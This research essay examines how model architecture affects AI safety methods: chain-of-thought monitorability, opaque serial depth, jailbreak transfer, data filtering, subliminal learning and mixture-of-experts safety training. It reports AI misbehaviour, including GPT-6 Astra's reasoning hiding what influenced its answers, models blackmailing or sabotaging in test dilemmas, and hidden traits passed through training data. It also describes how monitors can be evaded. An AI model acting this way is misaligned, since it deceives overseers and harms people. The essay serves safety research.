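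Older recurrent networks update a hidden state at every token, and each non-linear update has to wait for the previous one to finish. A chain of hidden computation can therefore run along the text from token to token, as well as up through the layers. Designs with continuous latent reasoning lengthen this chain much further. They feed the model's final hidden state back in as input in place of a written token, so each hidden "thought" adds a full pass through the layers.

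The table shows how much this matters for a 60-layer model. The unit is layer-steps, and each update of a recurrent state counts as one step.

| Design | Longest hidden path over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60 |
| Middle 20 layers run four times, separate cache for each loop | 120 |
| Non-linear recurrent layers | up to 1,060 |
| Final hidden state fed back 1,000 times | up to 60,000 |

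The Mamba and Gated DeltaNet layers in current hybrids also pass a state between tokens, but their updates are linear in that state. They have the form $S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + B_t$, where $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the layer's inputs and not on the state. Two updates in a row give

$$S_t = A_t A_{t-1}\, S_{t-2} + \left(A_t B_{t-1} + B_t\right)$$

which has the same form as one. A circuit can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results, and get through 131,072 tokens in 17 rounds. Because opaque serial depth refers to the shallowest circuit, a linear recurrence adds far less depth than the length of the text suggests.

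It still adds some depth. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, $A_t$ is a matrix, so each merge involves matrix products. If the keys have 128 numbers, a merge takes about nine steps, and 17 rounds take about 150 steps, compared with 17 for a sum in an attention layer. This probably helps explain why Redwood finds much more depth per layer in Kimi K3, which uses layers of this type, than in ordinary transformers. Redwood considers the increase somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but Redwood attributes this to a flaw in the measure, which counts long sequences of operations even when they do very little computing. Hybrids therefore don't threaten written reasoning the way deep loops or continuous thoughts would, but a company can't assume their extra depth is harmless.

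### What testers found in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first frontier model with both a credible report of recurrent depth and detailed public tests of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly using tests that the company had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. In each test, the model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. For example, testers might add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the answer. They might also ask which theorem the model used in a proof, or whether the model cheated on a coding task.

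The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra more often produced short or nearly empty chains of thought, which left out evidence the monitors needed. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed for longer chains.

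It remained even then in two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other involving health questions to which testers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of it. This is a more serious failure than brevity, because a monitor reading the text would find an explanation that looked complete.

Monitors that were given only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol. In the health test this was a real improvement, because Astra more often acknowledged the opinion in its final answer. In some other tests the gain came mainly from the monitor misjudging Sol. Monitors that were given everything, as OpenAI's are when Astra is in use, still did worse overall on Astra than on Sol.

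The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra on competition mathematics problems without letting it write any reasoning. AISI estimated its no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves in half of its attempts without a chain of thought. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

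*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon without chain of thought is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because existing tasks are too short to measure a horizon this long reliably. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives 5 to 9 minutes as the horizon predicted by the trend for models of Astra's general ability. The two ranges overlap slightly, so Astra might be close to the trend, but the more likely values are well above it.

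A third set of tests measured how well a model can control its chain of thought on request, for instance by reasoning only in lowercase letters. Such control weakens one reason for trusting the text, which is that models seemed unable to shape it, but it isn't evidence that a model is hiding anything. In March 2026 OpenAI had found little such control in any frontier reasoning model. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. AISI's own test gave 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, though control still fell as the reasoning got longer.

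One result supports the original argument for monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could use unrelated text to hide reasoning it needed to write down. Monitoring still seems to work when a task requires written reasoning, but fewer tasks now require it.

Astra may not be unusual in this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on pre-release tests of frontier models by AISI's researchers. It concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

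### What makes written reasoning less necessary

OpenAI's study of 10 November 2026 measured how well models perform without a chain of thought and how well they control their chain of thought. Both abilities should make monitoring harder, and the study looked for their causes across a model's whole development. Lower perplexity before fine-tuning and some architectural changes improved performance without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control over it. Both measures are imperfect proxies, since a model that can solve a problem without a chain of thought might still write out its reasoning.

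The link with perplexity is plausible because next-token prediction rewards reasoning that isn't written out. For example, a model will better predict the answer to a textbook calculation if it can finish the calculation before reading the answer.

A fit to the no-CoT time horizons of 35 open-weight models gives an idea of how slowly size alone extends what a model can do without writing. Doubling the horizon took 4.2 times as many parameters, so the horizon $H$ grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters $N$:

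$$H \propto N^{\,\ln 2/\ln 4.2} \approx N^{0.48}$$

On this trend, a model with ten times the parameters would have about three times the horizon. Astra's 30.9 minutes is 8.6 times Sol's 3.6, an increase that would take about 86 times as many parameters. Astra is very unlikely to be that much larger than Sol. But if its true horizon is only 8 minutes, about five times as many parameters would be enough.

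This calculation is rough because the trend comes from open-weight models, and Astra also benefited from changes in data and training that a parameter count doesn't capture. But it suggests that if AISI's figure is about right, something other than size contributed a great deal.

### The dispute over what changed in Astra

OpenAI's researchers mostly attribute the change to greater ability. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper, who was then working at OpenAI, wrote that the drop came from "a jump in intelligence" and not from training on the chain of thought or from architecture. The system card's claim about architecture is narrower. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's increased *control* over its reasoning, but it doesn't give the same assurance about what Astra can do without reasoning in text.

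Raschka argues that looping doesn't explain Astra's shorter reasoning either. An ordinary transformer would also write less if it had become better at the tasks, or if its developers had rewarded brevity. OpenAI's published samples partly fit this, since Sol already wrote more tersely than GPT-5.5 in the two examples that show all three models. A short chain of thought therefore doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning took place in hidden loops.

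*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too large for ability to be the only cause. As far as its author knows, nobody had predicted a fall of this size. Astra's control over its chain of thought also rose during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had reported in March that such training reduced this control. The essay names recurrent depth as one contributor, though perhaps a small one. It also suggests that newer training data may include many accounts of AI companies monitoring their models' reasoning, which a model could learn from.

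An intermediate position is that looping adds to a trend that would exist without it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity have longer no-CoT horizons after fine-tuning, and argues that architectural improvements such as looping can lengthen them further. draganover asks all frontier laboratories to publish the perplexity and no-CoT horizon of their models. If Astra's horizon were well above the trend line relating the two in OpenAI's other models, perplexity alone would not explain it.

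The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because a model's intelligence depends partly on its architecture. Extra loops can make a model more capable, as they did in NVIDIA's small model, and some of that improvement may show up as lower perplexity. A looped model could then fit the usual trend exactly, even though the loops determined its position on that trend. To find out whether looping has a further effect, researchers would need to test whether looped models reason better without writing than ordinary models with the same perplexity.

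Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's doesn't resolve the matter, because the tests compare Astra with Sol, not GPT-4. Depth could have more than doubled between Sol and Astra if Sol is shallower than GPT-4, or may hardly have changed if Sol is deeper. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing Sol's depth, or by testing Astra with fewer loops if its design allows that.

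On the evidence so far, looping is a plausible partial cause of Astra's greater ability without written reasoning, and it could have shortened Astra's chains of thought by making some of the writing unnecessary. It is a less likely cause of Astra's control over what it writes. But OpenAI found that this control was correlated with ability without a chain of thought, so looping may have contributed to the control too.

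### Could overseers read the loops instead?

Some researchers think the intermediate states of looped models could be easier to read than those of ordinary models of the same depth, because having a usable prediction after every loop may keep those states close to language. A monitor could then read the predictions along with the chain of thought. People who examined Huginn reported that they could decode its intermediate states.

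In an informal test on ByteDance's Ouro, the predicted token was the same after every loop for more than 95% of tokens. A monitor could therefore concentrate on the few tokens for which the prediction changed between loops. But many of those changes were only in phrasing, and none came with an explanation.

The decoded token is also only a summary of the model's state. When a model writes a token, the next pass starts from that token and the cache, so anything in neither is lost. Between loops, the model passes on its whole state, including whatever the decoded token leaves out. One researcher who worked with Huginn concluded that a looped model is probably easier to interpret than an ordinary model of equal depth but harder than one with the same number of parameters. The comparison by parameters matters more if developers use loops to add depth that their models wouldn't otherwise have.

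Opaque serial depth depends heavily on whether overseers can read intermediate states. Suppose the 60-layer model has 20 input layers, 20 looped layers and 20 output layers. If people could read its state after each loop, the longest hidden stretch would fall from 120 layer-steps to 40 (the input layers plus one loop). Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether states are readable by asking whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone. Redwood's rule would not count these states as readable, since they are not text and developers train through them.

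Diffusion language models raise the same issue on a larger scale. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines its text over as many as 48 steps. If the intermediate text and the vectors passed between steps are readable, the model's opaque serial depth is at most 23,571, or 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they aren't, it is about 48 times as large, or around a million. The paper counts operations differently from Redwood, so these figures can't be compared with Redwood's limit of 17,000 for open-weight models. Within the study, though, the result depends far more on whether the intermediate steps are judged readable than on the switch to diffusion.

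### Training models to explain themselves

If models write less because training has made them less inclined to, training might also reverse the change. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information. For a single prompt $x$, the standard definition is

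$$I(C;Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $c$ is the chain of thought and $y$ the output. Suppose a model chooses each of four answers equally often, and its chain of thought always settles which one it will give. Reading the chain raises the probability of the right guess from 0.25 to 1, which is worth 2 bits. A chain about something unrelated is worth nothing.

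The method needs no labels and no monitor. This is its main advantage over rewarding a model when its reasoning passes a monitor, which could teach the model to write whatever passes. Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three model organisms whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its chain of thought, another had learned to obscure it from a monitor, and the third had changed after training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without these problems, the method made it easier for monitors and probes to predict unsafe responses, and it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

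These results are a good reason not to treat the decline in Astra as irreversible. Most of Astra's gap came from short or empty chains of thought, which a reward for informative reasoning should help with. The reward might do less for the health questions. A chain of thought that gave plausible medical reasons for an answer would predict that answer well, and could earn a high reward, even if the patient's opinion had changed the answer.

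The reward also has less information to measure when a model doesn't need to reason. If a model gives one of two possible answers 98% of the time whatever it writes, no chain of thought can provide more than about 0.14 bits of information about the answer to that prompt. A developer could measure information across many prompts instead, but then a chain of thought could score well by repeating the answer. So the method may work best on problems where the model already relies partly on its chain of thought, and there are fewer of those as models improve.

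Recurrent depth would make this harder to fix by training alone. Training can make a deeply looped model write out more of its reasoning, but the model would still lack the limit that forces an ordinary transformer to do so. The model organisms that Bakker and Anwar repaired had acquired their faults through training. A similar test on looped models, with the same weights run at several depths, would show whether the reward still improves monitoring when the model can do more reasoning without text.

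## Whether evaluations, training data and training objectives are independent of architecture

Researchers often call evaluations, data filtering and preference training architecture-agnostic. This can mean that developers can use a method unchanged on a new architecture, or that the method also predicts or improves the model's behaviour as well as it did before. For example, a developer could apply Bakker and Anwar's reward unchanged to a looped transformer, but it might not help as much there. A description of a method is usually enough to tell whether developers can use it unchanged, but someone has to measure its effect on both architectures to find out whether it works as well.

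### What a test score predicts

Behavioural evaluations need only inputs and outputs, so they run unchanged on any system that takes and returns text. This includes evaluations in which an agent uses tools in a simulated workplace, since tool calls are text.

Testers want to use a score to predict how a model will behave on prompts they never tried. Suppose two models refuse all 400 harmful requests in a test, but one has learned to refuse harmful requests and the other has learned to refuse requests that contain certain words. The second will help anyone who rephrases a request to avoid those words. If a new architecture makes the second kind of learning more likely, a perfect score becomes weaker evidence of safety.

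Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that scores can be poor guides even when the architecture stays the same. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three one-billion-parameter transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which made 150 models. They tested every model 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get around safety training.

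The researchers then measured how closely each pair of models matched in which prompts worked on them. Two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. Changing the pretraining seed lowered it to 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. When two models came from different runs on the same data, the same jailbreak template worked best on both in only 27% of pairs.

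A new architecture normally requires a new pretraining run, so the list of prompts that break the model will change at least as much as it does between two runs on the same data. A tester who tries only the prompts that broke the last model will therefore tend to overestimate the new model's robustness. The error may be modest, because the most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on another run with the same data. The dataset also had more effect on how often a model broke overall than on which prompts broke it, and accounted for about half of the variation in the overall rate.

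A new architecture can also add weaknesses that existing tests don't cover. *CLASP* (2026), a paper on defending hybrid models, describes vulnerabilities in state-space models that pure transformers don't share. People who wrote tests for transformers had no reason to include prompts that target these vulnerabilities, so a hybrid could match a transformer's score and still be less safe.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

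Developers can filter training data before choosing an architecture. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, using questions about related but less dangerous knowledge as a proxy. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

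The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

All of these models were dense transformers with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia. The basic result should hold for other architectures, because no model can learn a fact from a document it never sees. It is less clear whether other architectures would resist fine-tuning as strongly, since that depends on how quickly a model learns from new text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a new hybrid with 7 billion parameters to Olmo 3, an existing transformer. The hybrid reached the same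 score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. If hybrids also learn faster during fine-tuning, an attacker might need fewer steps to restore what the filter removed.

Filtering also did not stop models from using dangerous information in their prompts. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before a question, the filtered models answered well. A model that is better at finding information in long texts could make more use of such passages. Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 on a long-text test at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, when both used the same method to extend their context. The same filter might therefore be less effective for a hybrid than for a transformer when both can search the web.

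Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful topics, did help against dangerous passages in the prompt. But it works on the activations of particular layers, so it depends more on the architecture than filtering does. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such a passage.

### Teaching reasons

Developers can add data as well as remove it. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its values, and to about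 1% with 85 million tokens of such examples.

A much smaller dataset did as well, with 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. It also led to better behaviour in a broader automated audit than training on the test-like dilemmas. This matters for evaluations too, because training on cases that resemble a test can improve the score much more than it improves the model. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

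Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Sonnet-class and Haiku-class models, whose architectures Anthropic doesn't publish. The paragraph in their limitations on generalisation across "scales and architectures" discusses only size and capability. They saw improvements in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but outsiders can't tell whether the architecture changed over that period, so this is little evidence about whether the results depend on architecture.

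They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on how AIs behave in the text it learned from, which includes a lot of science fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This explanation doesn't depend on attention heads, so the method should work to some extent on any model that learns from human writing. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because the advice dataset worked only by generalising from conversations to actions, and another architecture might generalise less well.

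### Data that affects one model and not another

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is the clearest case of data whose effect depends on the model that learns from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They remove anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the two models shared a base model, but not, for instance, when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

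*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows why the shared base matters in a simple case, a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has extra outputs that its training ignores. A student with the same starting weights is trained only to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it still gets better at recognising digits.

Suppose training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For a given noise image, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the extra outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

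$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the image shows. With two weights, $\Delta_T = (1,1)$, $J = (2,1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the student's weights change by $(0.6, 0.3)$. Both increase, as the teacher's did, including any that matter for digits. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the weight at a given position in the list then has a different function in each model. A hybrid and a standard transformer don't even have weight lists of the same length.

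In language models, the shared change seems to be largely a steering vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling a teacher model to love cats shifts its activations mainly in one direction, and that a student trained on its numbers learns a similar direction. Adding that vector makes the model favour cats, but it also makes some numbers slightly more likely, and which numbers depends on the model. A student from the same base model can therefore predict the teacher's numbers better by learning the vector, and so comes to favour cats too. When Blank and colleagues steered an OLMo model with its own trait vectors, the model got worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same traits.

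The effect depends on how researchers train and test the student. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for wolves appeared in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The preference disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small addition to them. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer in a small Pythia model when all the weights were trained.

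Tang and colleagues also found that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary for a preference to pass from teacher to student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which are both transformers but differ in design, only 14% of students did, with a median increase of 2.5 percentage points.

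Subliminal learning can transmit more serious traits too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that learned only from the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. Both came from a Qwen3.5 model, a family in which most layers use linear attention, so subliminal learning isn't confined to standard transformers.

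Models from different developers differ in their data and starting weights, and possibly in their layers, so a failed transfer such as the one from GPT-4.1 to Qwen can't be attributed to architecture. Even two transformers of identical design transfer traits only weakly if they start from different weights. Subliminal learning therefore shows that a dataset doesn't have the same effect on every model, but it doesn't show that the type of layer matters.

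A developer who trains a new hybrid on text from an older transformer would probably pass on fewer hidden traits than one who keeps the old weights, but relying on this would be unwise. When Tang and colleagues trained student models on the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

### Why training objectives apply almost everywhere

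Most safety training after pretraining adjusts how likely the model is to give particular answers. In reinforcement learning, developers sample an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, score it, and change the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the answer, and $A$ is positive if the answer scored better than expected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from pairs of answers in which people or another model preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, and minimises

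$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in the probabilities affects the loss. If $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.626.

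Neither formula contains a term for attention, a cache or a recurrent state. A model that writes from left to right gives a probability for each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the answer. Hybrids, mixture-of-experts models and looped transformers all do this, so only diffusion models need a substitute for that probability. But the formulas specify only which answers to favour, not how the network should produce them. The network can learn any computation that lowers the loss, and architectures differ in which computations they make possible.

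### Safety training that changes the router

A mixture-of-experts model can improve its behaviour in two ways. Training can correct the experts that produce harmful answers, or it can teach the router to send harmful requests to other experts. Suppose a router sends 90% of jailbreak prompts to expert A, which gives harmful help 80% of the time, and the rest to expert B, which does so 5% of the time. The overall rate is

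$$0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 72.5\%$$

If training reverses the router's preference, the rate falls to 12.5% even though neither expert has changed. Expert A then runs for few of the remaining training examples, so it gets little further correction. A prompt unlike those in training might still activate it.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found this kind of shortcut in real models. Ordinary safety training made the models refuse more harmful requests, but the improvement collapsed when the researchers restored the original routing. They instead trained only the experts most involved in unsafe answers, keeping the router fixed, and then trained the router separately so that disguised requests followed the same routes as plain ones. On OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, this gave nearly complete protection against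 the single-message jailbreaks they tried, with fewer needless refusals than ordinary training.

The ordinary training objective applied fully to these models and lowered the rate of harmful answers, but its effect was shallower than the score suggested. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether dense models do better, and they note that safety training takes similar shortcuts in other settings. Their results are good evidence that developers of mixture-of-experts models should test safety with the routing held fixed, but don't show that these models are less safe overall.

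Comparing released models doesn't answer that either. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families against a wide range of attacks. The three safest (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B) all use mixtures of experts. But all three reason before answering, and some dense models, such as Gemma-3-27B, were safer than much larger mixture-of-experts models. Li and colleagues concluded that the effect of mixture of experts on safety is unclear, because developers' training data, methods and effort on safety aren't comparable.

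Some of their other results suggest that training can easily outweigh any effect of architecture. Two versions of Qwen3-Next with the same base model, one trained to reason and one to answer directly, differed greatly in safety. Further training on another model's reasoning raised the success rate of one attack on Llama-3.1-70B from 7.9% to 58.6%, although the architecture stayed the same.

### What a controlled comparison would need

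Few studies hold the data and training fixed and change only the architecture, and most of those measure ability. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) compares hybrids of up to 3 billion parameters with other architectures on quality and efficiency. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) comes closer to what safety researchers need because it compares the robustness of Mamba and Pythia models of the same size trained on the same text. However, neither Mamba nor Pythia is a hybrid of the kind developers now release.

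Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 are probably the best existing pair of models for comparing architectures. Merrill and colleagues replaced Olmo 3's sliding-window attention layers, three quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet layers and kept most of the training recipe. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion, and the middle phase of its training used slightly different data and twice the batch size. The released version handles token positions differently. Merrill and colleagues also applied Olmo 3's later training to the hybrid as a proof of concept, so researchers could run safety tests on both models now.

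A stronger experiment would train both architectures from scratch on the same text with the same tokenizer, then give them the same safety training. It should measure behaviour before and after that training, because final scores alone can mislead. Suppose safety training reduces harmful answers from 40% to 10% in the transformer and from 30% to 10% in the hybrid. The models end up equal, but the training did less for the hybrid. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two changes:

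$$D = \left(y_H^{\text{after}} - y_H^{\text{before}}\right) - \left(y_T^{\text{after}} - y_T^{\text{before}}\right) = -20 - (-30) = 10 \text{ points}$$

Researchers would need several pretraining runs of each architecture to compare them. If the rate of harmful answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between one model of each kind has a standard error of $5\sqrt{2}$, or about 7 points. Training three of each reduces it to about 4, which is still too large to detect small effects. Fixing the random seed wouldn't help. Chang and colleagues retrained one of their models twice from its original seed, and the copies agreed with it on jailbreaks barely more than models with different seeds did.

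Their correlation of 0.811 between separate runs on the same data is a useful baseline. If jailbreak success correlated about that strongly between transformers and hybrids, changing the architecture would affect which jailbreaks work no more than changing the seed does. A correlation of 0.6 would mean that a transformer's known failures predict a hybrid's much less well.

The researchers would also have to decide what "the same training" means. Olmo Hybrid learned more from each token than Olmo 3 did, so models trained on the same amount of text won't have the same ability, and a difference in safety could simply reflect the difference in ability. If the researchers saved versions of each model throughout training, they could compare the models both at the same amount of text and at the same ability. Training settings tuned on transformers may also suit hybrids less well, so giving each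 architecture the same amount of tuning would be fairer than giving both the same settings.

Each comparison should change only one thing. Qwen3.5's largest model differs from Llama 3 in both its attention and its use of experts, so comparing the two models couldn't separate the effects of these differences. The tests should include attacks designed for each architecture and, for looped models, several loop counts.

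Much of this research could be done with small models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training six models the size of those Chang and colleagues used, each with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text, would take about a sixth of the computation used for one *Deep Ignorance* model. These models would be enough to study filtering, refusals and jailbreaks, but probably not blackmail in a simulated company, which requires a model that is a competent agent. For that, researchers would need a frontier developer to train matched models, or at least to share the results when it tries the same safety training on two architectures.

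## How researchers weigh investment under this risk

Matched comparisons between architectures would help a research group predict how much of its work will carry over. Few exist, so for now groups have to choose projects based on rough guesses. The earlier example group, with money for ten people over three years, might have to choose between mapping the attention heads that a model uses when it lies and building a dataset that trains models to be honest.

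### A simple model of the choice

Let $V$ be what a project is worth if the architecture stays the same, and $p$ the chance that developers change it before anyone needs the work. Let $t$ be the share of that worth that transfers to the new design, and $c$ the cost of adapting the work. The expected value is then

$$V(1-p) + p\,(tV - c) = V(1 - p + pt) - pc$$

Suppose that $p = 0.5$ and that adapting the work requires no extra resources. The map is worth $0.6V$ if its $t$ is 0.2, and the dataset is worth $0.95V$ if its $t$ is 0.9. To match the dataset overall, the map would have to be worth about 1.6 times as much under the present architecture.

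These numbers are illustrative. Studies of Mamba and Qwen3.5 give some reason to expect a lower $t$ for lists of components than for training data, but nobody has measured either value. The map needs to be worth 1.2 times as much as the dataset at $p = 0.2$, 3.25 times as much at $p = 0.9$, and $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ times as much if a change is certain. People's estimates of how much a piece of research would reduce the risk from AI probably differ by more than a factor of 4.5, so the group might learn more by thinking harder about $V$ than by forecasting architectures.

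The group doesn't have to adapt the map, so the formula should replace $tV - c$ with zero whenever it is negative. With $t = 0.2$ and $c = 0.3V$, the uncorrected formula gives $0.45V$, but a group that dropped the map after the change would expect $0.5V$. The cost $c$ should also cover only what the new architecture adds, because researchers have to retrain probes and feature dictionaries for every new model anyway.

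The value of $p$ also differs between projects, because looping and linear attention threaten different methods. Part of the change has already happened among open-weight models. A researcher whose work assumes full attention in every layer should set $p$ close to 1 for a model like Qwen3.5, though $t$ could still be fairly high if the remaining attention layers perform the function that the research describes.

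### When the work pays off

The chance of a change grows with time, so a project that pays off quickly runs less risk. Suppose a relevant change is equally likely in every year that passes without one, and that the chance reaches one half after three years. After $\tau$ years it is

$$p(\tau) = 1 - 0.5^{\tau/3}$$

The table applies this to the map and the dataset, again with no cost of adaptation.

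| Work pays off after | Chance of a change | Value of the map | Value of the dataset | How much more the map must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11% | $0.91V$ | $0.99V$ | 1.1 times |
| 18 months | 29% | $0.77V$ | $0.97V$ | 1.3 times |
| 3 years | 50% | $0.60V$ | $0.95V$ | 1.6 times |
| 5 years | 69% | $0.45V$ | $0.93V$ | 2.1 times |
| 10 years | 90% | $0.28V$ | $0.91V$ | 3.3 times |

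These figures treat each project as if people used it once, on a particular date. A monitor or a dataset is useful from the day it is ready, and what it achieves before the change isn't lost afterwards. If a share $u$ of the benefit comes before the change, the value with $c = 0$ is

$$V\left[\,1 - p + p\left(u + (1-u)\,t\right)\right]$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $u = 0.5$, the map is worth $0.8V$ and the dataset $0.975V$, so the ratio of the dataset's value to the map's falls from 1.6 to 1.2. A finding that helps investigators explain an incident next spring has already provided much of its value by the time the model is retired.

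### Shared failures, skills and cheap replication

The formula values projects one at a time, but a single change can ruin many of them. Suppose a company has two monitors, each with a 50% chance of surviving the next architecture. If any change that breaks one also breaks the other, there is a 50% chance that at least one survives. If their failures are independent, the chance is 75%. The expected number of survivors is one in both cases, so adding up the values of separate projects hides the difference. This is a reason to pair a monitor that reads activations with one that reads written reasoning, and not to fund two circuit studies that both need attention heads. A funder with many grants can spread the risk more easily than a group of ten people.

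A project also has value beyond its findings. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, reports that the skills, tools and tastes of interpretability researchers transfer well to other safety problems. It adds that most insights from studying a model far from future systems are not directly useful and mainly show which methods work. Suppose half of the map's worth is in the list of heads, with $t = 0.2$, and half is in a new procedure for finding them, with $t = 0.8$. The whole project then has $t = 0.5$ and is worth $0.75V$ at even odds of a change. To get the extra value, the group would have to write up the procedure so that others could use it on models without the same heads.

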